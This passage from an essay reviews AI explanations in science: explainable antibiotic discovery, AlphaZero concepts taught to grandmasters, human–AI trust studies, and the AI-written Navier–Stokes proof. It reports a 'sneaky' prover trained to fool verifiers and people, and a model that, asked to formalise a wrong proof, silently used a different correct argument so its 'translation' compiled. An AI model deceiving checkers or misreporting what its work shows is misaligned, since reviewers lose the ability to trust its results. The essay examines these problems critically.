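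The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, about one for every 43,000 the model had scored. Compounds in a structural class based on one of the rationales were more likely to be active. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review, reports that one new class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and was effective in infected mice.

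A score applies to only one molecule, so if that molecule fails in the laboratory, chemists learn little about the other twelve million. An explanation based on a fragment applies to every molecule that contains it, so a batch of tests can provide evidence for or against it. The higher success rate is therefore evidence that the fragments were relevant to how the molecules behave in the laboratory. It isn't conclusive, because compounds with a clear rationale may also have had higher scores. A stricter test would keep the fragment and change the rest of the molecule, then change the fragment and keep the rest.

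Chemists can also use a fragment in ways they can't use a score. If the fragment is the ring at the core of penicillin, they know the model has rediscovered an old family of drugs, and they can turn to other candidates. If it is a group that tends to damage human cells, they have a reason to distrust the toxicity prediction. They can also search catalogues for other compounds that contain a fragment, or design new ones around it.

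The fragment gave chemists a hypothesis that, as Oh and Jin would insist, they still had to test. It did not show how the compounds kill bacteria. Researchers needed separate laboratory experiments to investigate that. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says the team has "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds dissipate the proton motive force, the difference in charge and acidity across a bacterium's membrane that powers the cell.

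An earlier discovery shows that explanations are not necessary for finding a drug. In 2020, Stokes and colleagues trained a model without explanations on 2,335 compounds and found halicin, an antibiotic that looks unlike known ones. The review describes Wong's approach as a significant advance over this "black-box" search. It cites halicin's low similarity to known antibiotics (about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1) as evidence that halicin lacked a mechanistic explanation, but low similarity shows only that the molecule is unusual. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* reports that halicin has a novel mechanism of action, so researchers could study how it works without an explanation from the model. Wong's team also did not compare chemists who had the fragments with chemists who had only the scores, which would be the way to measure how much the explanations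 helped.

Other groups have since built similar explanations into their searches. *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* describes MFAGCN, a network that predicts antibacterial activity from a molecule's graph and three standard lists of its structural features. It also helps chemists identify the groups of atoms that influence this activity. *A Computational Workflow* uses explainable AI to choose antimicrobial natural products. These are often complicated molecules that typical screening libraries represent poorly, so chemists have more reason than usual to check the basis for a prediction. Collins' laboratory has used the 2023 study's findings to design more candidates, and Phare Bio, a nonprofit he helped start, took on analyzing the compounds' chemistry and possible clinical use.

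### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Wong's team tested its explanations on bacteria, but a test of understanding needs human participants. Chess suits such a test because programs play far better than any human and moves are easy to score. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; first version 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted ideas from the program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

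When AlphaZero considers a position, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a Monte Carlo tree search explores how the game might continue. The team compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had searched and rated lower. The network represents each position as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a second list, v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that at every step

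v · z (preferred line) ≥ v · z (rejected line)

The vector v then represents something the preferred plan has more of, such as active pieces. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The team called each such vector a concept. As examples of each concept, they collected other positions where the same inequality held.

Most of these vectors would be useless to a student, so the team filtered them in two ways. First they tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. Then they checked whether each remaining concept was easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's own games than from patterns in human games, and dropped 27.1% of them. About 1.7% of the original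 concepts passed both filters.

The grandmasters had all held a world championship title, and one or more still did. Each of them worked on three or four concepts, different ones for each player, in three phases:

1. They solved four puzzles per concept, which gave a baseline.
2. They studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. They solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

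The team split the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never told the players which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

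The changes here were calculated from the counts. Schut and colleagues report +6 for the fourth player, which would be correct if the last test had contained 16 puzzles.

All four improved, but the evidence is weaker than Schut and colleagues suggest. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They report a standard error of 0.12 for that average. If they mean the usual standard error across concepts, it can't be below about 0.3 with those counts. At 0.3 the gain would still be statistically significant, but a simple test that counts only the eight rises and two falls gives a p-value of 0.11. The team calls the result a proof of concept and says a larger study is necessary.

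The experiment with grandmasters also had no control group. Players who had just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's strange moves may have started looking for strange moves in general, without learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think top players are less susceptible to it because they look for unobvious ideas anyway. The experiment with the AI student did have a control, and that student, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, learned less. But the students trained on one concept also got better at random positions, so some of what the examples taught them was more general than the concept, and the same may be true of the grandmasters.

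In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where it provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The purpose of this detour is easy to miss. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. One player went from solving none of four puzzles on the concept this puzzle tested to solving two of four.

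This tests understanding because the positions are new. A player who saw the same puzzle again could answer from memory, but in a new position the player has to notice that the idea applies and work out which move carries it out. Schut and colleagues include this use of knowledge in their definition of a concept, which is a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another to help it solve a task. Krenn and colleagues use a similar criterion for understanding.

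The grandmasters got only examples and the moves AlphaZero preferred, with no verbal explanation. The researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the examples of a concept have in common, and that their own descriptions may miss part of it. So people seem able to use an idea that nobody can yet put into words, and a reviewer who asked for a written explanation would miss it. The experiment doesn't reach Michie's highest grade of machine learning, which King adopted, because the researchers didn't compare the players with others who studied ordinary chess material for the same time.

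### Explanations that win agreement

Unlike the grandmasters, who could assume that AlphaZero was right, a reviewer has to decide whether to believe the AI. An explanation can mislead the reviewer by making a wrong answer more convincing.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether people working with an AI about as accurate as they were could do better than either alone, which they call complementary performance. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered logic questions from an American law-school entrance test. The AI recommended an answer and, in some conditions, also explained it.

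Advice from the AI did produce such improvements, but adding explanations did not increase them. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

A made-up example shows how these results fit together. Suppose a person and an AI each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 64 questions and both are wrong on 4. They disagree on the other 32, and each is right on 16 of those. The team's score then depends on when the person defers to the AI.

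| What the person sees | Gives way when the AI is right (of 16) | Gives way when the AI is wrong (of 16) | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 12 | 4 | 88 |
| The answer and a persuasive explanation | 14 | 6 | 88 |
| The answer and an explanation that exposes errors | 14 | 2 | 92 |

A persuasive explanation increases people's acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, so the benefit and the harm cancel out. To raise people's scores, an explanation has to affect their judgments of right and wrong answers differently.

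Earlier studies found that explanations improved decisions, but Bansal and colleagues point out that this happened only when the AI alone did better than both the person and the team. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, anything that makes the person agree with the AI more often will tend to raise the team's accuracy, even an explanation with no relevant content. The person would do better still by accepting every answer. Higher accuracy in these cases is therefore not evidence that explanations made people better judges.

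The participants were not scientists assessing results in their own field, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the experiment shows why a reviewer's satisfaction with an explanation is poor evidence that the result is right. Untested reasons like those in Jr. AI Scientist's papers can raise a reader's confidence in a chance result as easily as in a real one.

### Explanations that make checking easier

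Experiments on AI advice have given inconsistent results. To account for them, Fok and Weld (2023) propose in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. In their view, it is not enough for an explanation to be easy to interpret or to describe the AI's reasoning step by step.

Suppose a program reports that 8,051 is not a prime number. A model explanation might identify which digits most influenced the output, but even if it were perfectly faithful, the reader would still have to trust the program. If the program also reports that 8,051 = 83 × 97, the reader can multiply the two numbers to check the answer without relying on the program, though the factorization does not show how the program found it.

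Fok and Weld also claim, more pessimistically, that in most tasks no method of explanation makes an answer easy to verify. A list of influential words cannot prove that a review is positive or that a defendant will reoffend, and the motivation section of a research proposal cannot prove that the method will work.

Scientists can collect more evidence, which the participants in these experiments could not do. A chemist can't verify an antibiotic by looking at a fragment, but the fragment suggests which compounds to test next, and those tests can show that the explanation was wrong. Links from a research report to its code similarly show the reader where to look. The theory also covers these cases if verification includes slow and expensive checks, but it then predicts that an explanation helps little when a reviewer has no time to carry them out.

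Fok and Weld distinguish two ways of judging whether someone relied on an AI appropriately. Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether the AI was right in that case, and strategy-graded reliance by whether trusting it was sensible given what the person knew. A referee who accepts a calculation from a program that is right 99% of the time has followed a good strategy, even if this calculation turns out to be wrong. Reviewers rarely have such a figure for new research agents, so they can't easily tell whether their strategy is good.

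If checking is what matters, developers can train models to write solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this on primary-school mathematics problems. They call the property legibility, and found that training a model only to get the right answer can reduce it. Their alternative is a game between three kinds of model:

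- A small "verifier" learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepts.

The team repeated the training in rounds. Each new verifier was trained on the sneaky prover's best tricks, and the provers were then trained to convince that verifier. Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier harder to fool.

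Kirchner and colleagues then gave the solutions to people who had limited time to check them. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, although the training had involved only a small verifier model. The researchers therefore consider such training a practical way to make large models' output more legible to people.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The verifier could learn from each round of deception, but the human checkers could not. So the method makes honest solutions easier to check but also produces a model that is better at misleading people. Its benefit depends on knowing which prover wrote the solution. If developers train an agent against an AI reviewer and don't penalize fabrication, the agent's position is more like the sneaky prover's.

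The other limitation is that the verifier learns from solutions already marked right or wrong. Primary-school mathematics is easy to mark, but open research questions have no known answers, so developers would have to hope that legibility learned on solved problems carries over to unsolved ones.

### Feeling that one understands

While Bansal and colleagues studied single decisions, Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, examine what happens to a whole field when its members come to trust AI. They argue that science could enter a phase in which researchers produce more but understand less.

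They find four roles in the literature that scientists hope AI will fill. An Oracle searches and summarises papers and suggests hypotheses. A Surrogate generates data in place of measurements or human participants. A Quant analyses datasets too large or complex for people. An Arbiter judges papers and predicts which findings will replicate. In each role, AI is supposed to overcome either people's limited time and attention or their bias.

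Nobody can know everything, so people trust others who know more. The experiments that Messeri and Crockett cite suggest that people extend this trust to AI more readily when a task seems objective, needs careful thought, gets harder or comes with a heavy workload, and when human bias would be unwelcome. Scientific work fits these conditions well, and refereeing thousands of lines of an agent's code fits them even better.

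People who rely on someone else's knowledge can mistake it for their own. In one experiment, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, though they had no basis for this. In other experiments, people who had searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew, as did students who had answered test questions with an AI's help. People also prefer explanations that are simple, broad and quantitative. AI tools are good at supplying such explanations, which produce a feeling of understanding that isn't always accurate.

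Messeri and Crockett distinguish three illusions that could follow.

| Illusion | What scientists believe | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory depth | They understand a phenomenon in depth | They understand it less well than they think, for example because they treat an accurate predictive model as an account of the cause |
| Exploratory breadth | They are exploring every testable hypothesis | They are exploring the hypotheses that AI tools are good at testing |
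| Objectivity | The AI has no point of view, or represents all of them | It carries the point of view of its training data and its developers |

The last two come from what they call scientific monocultures. Just as a farm that grows one crop is efficient but vulnerable to a single disease, researchers who all use the same tools may ask fewer kinds of question and make the same errors. They give the example of the social sciences, where, as online studies became popular, researchers used more questionnaires and measured behaviour less, because questionnaires are easy to put online.

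They say scientists can use AI at low risk for routine tasks or for work they could do themselves, such as writing code. They also recommend teams whose members have different training and backgrounds. But they don't expect better models to remove the problem, because it comes from people trusting the tool too much, and a more convincing tool may make that worse.

The argument is strongest on explanatory depth, where experiments support each step, although most of that evidence comes from members of the public and students. Specialists may be better at noticing the limits of their knowledge, or they may be worse at it because they are more confident. The claim about monocultures was mostly a forecast in 2024, but some later evidence fits it. For example, Kim and colleagues found overlap between AI reviewers' criticisms, as would be expected in a peer-review monoculture.

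The chess study suggests, by contrast, that an AI can widen what experts consider, at least when it has learned independently of them and someone makes the effort to teach them what it found. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, and its ideas led the grandmasters to moves they described as "not natural" and "something new". A language model that has learned mostly from human writing may be less likely to widen what experts consider.

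One can also object that science has always relied on understanding that no single person has. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, makes this point in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, though not in reply to Messeri and Crockett. He says some papers have 20 authors who each understand one part, while nobody understands the whole, "And that's fine." Messeri and Crockett's account of shared knowledge allows for this. But every part of such a paper has an author who can answer questions about it, whereas an AI-written result may contain parts that no person has ever understood.

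Researchers can measure illusions of understanding by asking people how well they understand something and then testing them. The studies of internet searches and students used this method and found a gap between perceived and actual understanding. The grandmasters' praise for AlphaZero's ideas ("clever", "very nice") is weak evidence of understanding by itself, because people under an illusion say such things too. Their puzzle scores are better evidence, and the scores did not improve on five of the 13 concepts.

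### Good writing as a signal

Reviewers who can't check everything look for signs of quality, and one of the oldest is good writing. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that bad mathematicians used to write badly too and emphasise the wrong things. A referee could often tell from the prose that a proof was not worth reading closely, but Tao said AI "has broken that signal."

Suppose half of all submitted proofs are correct, and 80% of the correct ones but only 20% of the wrong ones are well written. A well-written proof is then correct 80% of the time. If AI makes every proof well written, that figure falls to 50%, and referees can no longer use the quality of the writing to judge whether a proof is correct. They have to check every proof with the same care, even though the proofs are no worse than before.

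At a meeting in 2025, a group of mathematicians tested OpenAI's o4-mini and were amazed at how much it sounded like a real mathematician when it presented a complex proof. One of them, Ken Ono, acknowledged that its answers might be convincing but wrong. Terence Tao thinks AI is much better at sounding right than at being right. Later models make fewer mistakes, but as long as their wrong proofs read as well as their right ones, readers can't tell them apart by style.

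Good writing has never guaranteed that a proof is correct. In 1993 Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's last theorem to great applause, but a referee found a serious flaw during peer review, and Wiles took another year to repair it. The referee found the flaw by working through the argument, which takes expertise and a lot of time. AI systems can now produce proofs much faster than experts can read them. Tao suggests making AI systems write their proofs in a formal language such as Lean, so that nobody has to judge the argument by its prose. He says this would, in principle, solve most of the problem of proofs that are convincing but wrong.

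## The Navier–Stokes proof that passed a machine check and was hard to read

In September 2026, OpenAI published a long AI-written proof along with a Lean version, roughly as Tao recommends. The computer check convinced most mathematicians that the theorem was true, but they learned very little from the paper. A later comparison found places where the argument in the paper differs from the one in the Lean code.

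### The problem and what OpenAI released

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, or "blow-up", in which the speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth out motion. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the mathematician Diego Córdoba says that ten years ago nobody believed these equations had a singularity.

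In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The official description lists four statements, labelled A to D, and a proof of any one of them would solve the problem. Under A and B, smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts on the fluid, while under C and D, solutions can break down when a suitable smooth force acts on it.

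OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announces a proof of statements C and D of the official problem. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms that spirals inward and stretches out, spinning ever faster while its total energy stays finite. This meets the problem's conditions but leaves open whether a fluid with no force on it can also blow up.

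An unreleased model found the proof. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. OpenAI released the Lean code along with a 166-page manuscript for people to read.

The agents built on earlier work by Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed a way to construct a singularity from infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution on its own. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so the resulting solutions did not meet the conditions of the prize. According to Quanta Magazine, the missing step was to find a cascade of layers whose combined force stays smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had just taken that step for the Euler equations,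 which describe fluids without viscosity, also with a lot of help from AI.

### How Lean works

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a finished proof follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so an unreliable author can still produce a reliable one. This short example proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

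```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement that if *a* is twice some whole number *m*, and *b* is twice some whole number *n*, then *a* + *b* is twice some whole number *k*. The other lines are the proof, which gives *m* + *n* as the value of *k* and leaves the arithmetic to a built-in procedure called `omega`. If the proof gave *m* + *n* + 1 instead, the check would fail.

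A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip the proof but has to read the statement. If the author had typed 1 instead of 2 throughout, the file would still pass the check, but it would prove only that the sum of two whole numbers is a whole number. The reader also has to check that the author has not left a gap with the keyword `sorry` or added extra axioms, which Lean can list.

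For Navier–Stokes, someone has to check that the formal statement matches the Clay Institute's, including the definitions of a smooth force, finite energy and a solution. This is much less work than reading the whole proof.

| Question | Does a successful check answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement follow from the definitions and axioms? | Yes |
| Is the formal statement the one people wanted to prove? | No, someone has to read it |
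| Is the argument in the paper the same as the one in the code? | No, someone has to compare them |
| Is the argument in the paper correct? | Only if it matches the code |
| Why is the theorem true? | No |

Formal proofs used to be rare because they took so long to write. Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that formalising proofs was excruciatingly tedious until very recently, and notes that several other AI proofs have also come with Lean versions. A person who formalised a proof had to work through every step and usually learned a lot about it. Now that a model can formalise a 166-page result in less than a day, checking a proof this way no longer requires anyone to understand it.

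### What mathematicians could not get from the text

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) asked mathematicians about the manuscript two weeks after its release. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the Lean code compiled and mathematicians seemed to agree that the proof was correct. But he said the paper was "not written for humans". It doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how its ideas connect to other problems. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to get any human understanding out of the paper.

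A specialist would look for this sort of guidance first. Someone who knows the layer method wants to find the step that keeps the combined force smooth and see whether the same trick would work on other equations. OpenAI's announcement explains roughly that terms in the equations, such as acceleration and viscosity, grow very large but cancel almost exactly, leaving a smooth force. To learn how the cancellation works, the reader has to find the few estimates responsible for it among 166 pages of estimates that all look equally important.

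Buckmaster called OpenAI's paper "terribly written". He is not neutral, because he believes OpenAI knew more about his approach than it admits. OpenAI denies seeing his work before its release, though it cannot rule out that de-identified data from his use of its products helped to improve its models. But Buckmaster is just as hard on his own three AI-assisted papers. He told NPR that they were rushed out and not very well written, though the introduction has the key ideas. According to Quanta Magazine, he called one of them "AI slop" and said the first language-model proof Alpöge sent him was the most horrendous he had ever read. So the poor writing is not specific to OpenAI, and human co-authors do not fix it unless they have time to rewrite the text.

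The Lean code is almost perfectly traceable, since a reader can follow the theorem back to the axioms, but it does almost nothing to help the reader understand the proof. The manuscript was supposed to do that, and Gómez-Serrano thinks it still could after "some serious re-writing".

### The Fields medallists' statement

Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint statement on Terence Tao's blog, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories, including Tao and Maynard, argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because the companies and mathematicians want different things from a solution.

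In AI evaluation terms, a solved problem is a proxy measure, and the signatories call it "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. It used to be a good proxy because nobody could solve a famous problem without finding new ideas. Other mathematicians would then study those ideas in talks, simplify them, and eventually turn them into a textbook chapter that a student could follow. If a system can reach the answer without producing anything people can study, a solved problem is no longer a reliable sign of conceptual understanding.

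The signatories also object to how companies release their results. Rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new methods or cite the earlier work they depend on, which raises questions of attribution and plagiarism. They add that an AI's ideas cannot become part of mathematics unless mathematicians are willing to develop them and pass them on. Finally, they worry that students, who are often given problems because working on them is instructive, will lose that training if a model can answer the problems directly.

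They do not reject AI, which they say could speed up genuine understanding. Nor does their statement claim that OpenAI's proof is wrong.

### Where the paper and the code differ

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared parts of the manuscript with the Lean code. It distinguishes two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In one, an AI must produce any Lean proof of a given theorem, with a written proof as a guide. In the other, it must translate the written proof itself, so that each definition, lemma and argument means the same in the code as in the text. Only success at the second task shows that the written proof is correct.

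They illustrate the difference with a small theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the file compiled. Anyone who saw only that the "translation" had passed would have concluded that the wrong proof was right.

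One would expect this from a system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. The process doesn't test whether the code still follows the original argument, and if that argument has a mistake, the system can only succeed by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues give two examples from the Navier–Stokes proof. The simpler one is Lemma 8.6, about the equation

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F

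where F is a known smooth function that repeats in both directions and averages to zero, and φ is the unknown. The lemma limits how large φ and its first *m* derivatives can be. In the paper, the limit depends on the size of F and its first *m* + 4 derivatives. In the closest Lean theorem, it depends on *m* + 5.

The extra derivative comes from the way each proof adds up an infinite series. Both proofs split F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), and divide each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, up to a constant factor, to get the corresponding wave in φ. Because √2 is irrational, this number is zero only when k₁ and k₂ are both zero, but it can be small. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.03, so the division makes that wave about 34 times larger. The paper shows that the division multiplies a wave's size by at most a constant times 1 + |k|, where |k| is the length of k.

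The rest is a matter of counting powers:

1. If F has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave k is no larger than a constant divided by (1 + |k|)<sup>m+4</sup>.
2. Dividing to get φ uses up one of these powers, and taking *m* derivatives of φ uses up *m* more. This leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³.
3. The number of waves with |k| close to r is roughly proportional to r, so their total contribution is about r × 1/r³ = 1/r². The sum of 1/r² over all r is finite, so φ has the required bound.

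With one derivative fewer, step 3 would give the sum of 1/r, which is infinite, so this argument needs at least four extra derivatives. The Lean proof sums a series with a fourth power instead of a third, which requires a fifth derivative.

The steps above support the paper's bound, so this mismatch does not reveal a mistake in the paper. The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more about F, but F has derivatives of every order, and the weaker bound was evidently enough for the rest of the Lean proof. Still, Lean checked a different lemma, so readers can't rely on that check for Lemma 8.6 as the paper states it.

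In the second example, the method changes as well. This part of the paper shows that two solutions of the constructed problem must have the same velocity. The step is needed because statement C is that no smooth solution exists, so finding one solution that blows up is not enough. The paper bounds a term involving pressure by citing a standard theorem about certain operators. The Lean proof avoids that theorem, splits the integral differently, and ends with a bound that also depends on how quickly the velocity varies in space. Neither bound can easily replace the other. The model may have found it easier to avoid the theorem because a Lean proof needs any theorem it uses to be in Lean too, whereas a paper can cite a textbook.

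Bastounis and colleagues say that they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they do not estimate how much of the paper differs from the code. They present two passages, with GPT-6 Astra's account of the discrepancies in each. Their prompts told the model that they suspected a mistranslation, which encourages it to find one, but they confirmed both cases by comparing the formulas and the code themselves. The model took about three minutes on each passage. GPT-6 Astra also wrote the Lean version, so it is a little odd that nobody had asked it to do this before the release.

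### Why a faithful translation is hard to guarantee

A theorem still holds when only its argument is mistranslated. Mistranslating the statement is worse, because the machine then checks the wrong theorem. Bastounis and colleagues construct an example with the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0. Suppose a textbook defines N as the smallest natural number n for which this equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

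The N in the textbook's remark does not exist, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's usual function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives N = 0 and r = 1, and the check succeeds.

They generalize from examples like this by replacing the equation with an arbitrary polynomial equation in n and at least nine other unknowns. They prove that no algorithm can tell, for every such equation, whether N exists. This holds even if the algorithm can consult an oracle for the halting problem, which would tell it whether any given program ever stops. No ordinary program can do that in every case. More complicated definitions make the problem harder still, without any upper limit. They conclude that no AI can always either translate a text faithfully or correctly report that it has no faithful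 translation.

The theorem is sound, but it has less to do with Navier–Stokes than the paper's framing suggests. It rules out a translator that gets every possible text right, whether that translator is a machine or a person following an algorithm, but it does not show that any particular paper is hard to translate. A translator can also avoid the difficulty by using another function in Lean's library for the smallest number with a given property, one that requires a proof that such a number exists. The translation would then not compile until someone supplied the proof, which would expose the textbook's hidden assumption. The theorem excludes this option because it requires a definite verdict every time.

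In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked through the results. The project had reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalised, but one of them, Jack McCarthy, could not find one without a fatal error. These are forum comments, not a systematic audit, but the project had relied mostly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful, and those models evidently missed many errors.

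Translating a textbook is a harder test than translating a single famous theorem, because thousands of statements need checking and few people will read them all. Navier–Stokes has one main statement, which many experts have a reason to examine. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which 16 researchers published in June 2026, had already warned that the translation between human and computer versions is the weak point of formal proofs.

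### OpenAI's reply

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, who led the comparison, thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. His judgment is better evidence than successful compilation, since he had looked closely at the code and had no reason to be generous. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

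If so, the proof that passed the machine check exists only as Lean code, and the English manuscript contains a different proof that has not been fully checked. Mathematicians agree that "the proof" is correct, but their agreement applies to the code, and the people spending weeks on the manuscript are studying the other proof. If they find a gap in it, the theorem will still be true, but they can't assume that the code fills the gap, because it may take a different route at that point.

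One remedy would be to write a new paper from the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would then have to check the translation from Lean into prose. They are right, but this would be easier if every lemma in the new paper linked to the matching Lean theorem, because a reader could compare them one at a time and check only the lemmas they cared about. Writing the paper from the code would also mean that any error was in the description of a correct proof.

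On 21 September, OpenAI set up an advisory group of mathematicians to help review and communicate its results. The group has no say over how fast OpenAI pursues new ones. Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' statement, is a member. Mathematicians at a meeting in London on 29 October were still unhappy, partly because OpenAI was withholding the text of a newer proof about Yang–Mills theory. Kevin Buzzard, who works with Lean, said at the meeting that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

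### The unit distance problem

An earlier result shows another way of doing it. Suppose you place n points on a flat surface and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and four points forming two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs are possible for large n. He found arrangements, based on a square grid, in which the number grows slightly faster than n, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, he conjectured that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs is below n<sup>1+ε</sup> once n is large enough.

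OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The proof shows that, for some fixed ε, there are arrangements with at least n<sup>1+ε</sup> pairs for arbitrarily large n. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

People who had worked through the argument wrote the companion paper. Readers can ask them why a step is there or whether the idea might work elsewhere, but they had nobody to ask about the Navier–Stokes manuscript when it came out. The companion paper's writers also checked the same argument they explained, so their check did not depend on a text matching separate code.

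Human referees miss errors, and for a long and technical proof, a Lean check is far more reliable than a few readers. But the two methods can be used together. OpenAI could have given the Navier–Stokes manuscript to a few specialists for some months and published their explanation along with the Lean code, but it chose to publish three days after the agents found the proof.

### Whether a verified proof is enough

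Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians can build on a machine's verified theorems without digesting the proofs, because they already routinely do this with other theorems. His reply to the medallists is one of the two in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding changes over time. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He adds that interpreting AI proofs may push mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding.

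The comparison with existing theorems is fair for a person who uses a theorem, but less fair for the field as a whole. Somebody can usually explain each part of a human proof, as in Buzzard's example of papers by 20 authors, but this may not be true of a machine's proof.

On the other side, Maynard told NPR that the problem was never only about the answer. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, compares an AI solution to being airdropped onto the summit of Everest, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives an example of what someone can learn while attempting a proof. At about eleven, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's last theorem, but he noticed that repeatedly taking differences of the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 gives 7, 19, 37, 61, then 12, 18, 24, and then 6, 6. He worked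 out that doing this with nth powers always leads to the constant n!.

The value of an unreadable proof depends a lot on what people want the theorem for. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A verified proof of it would turn all of them into theorems, even if nobody could read the proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that such an answer would be useful by itself, but they expect most of the value to come from the methods.

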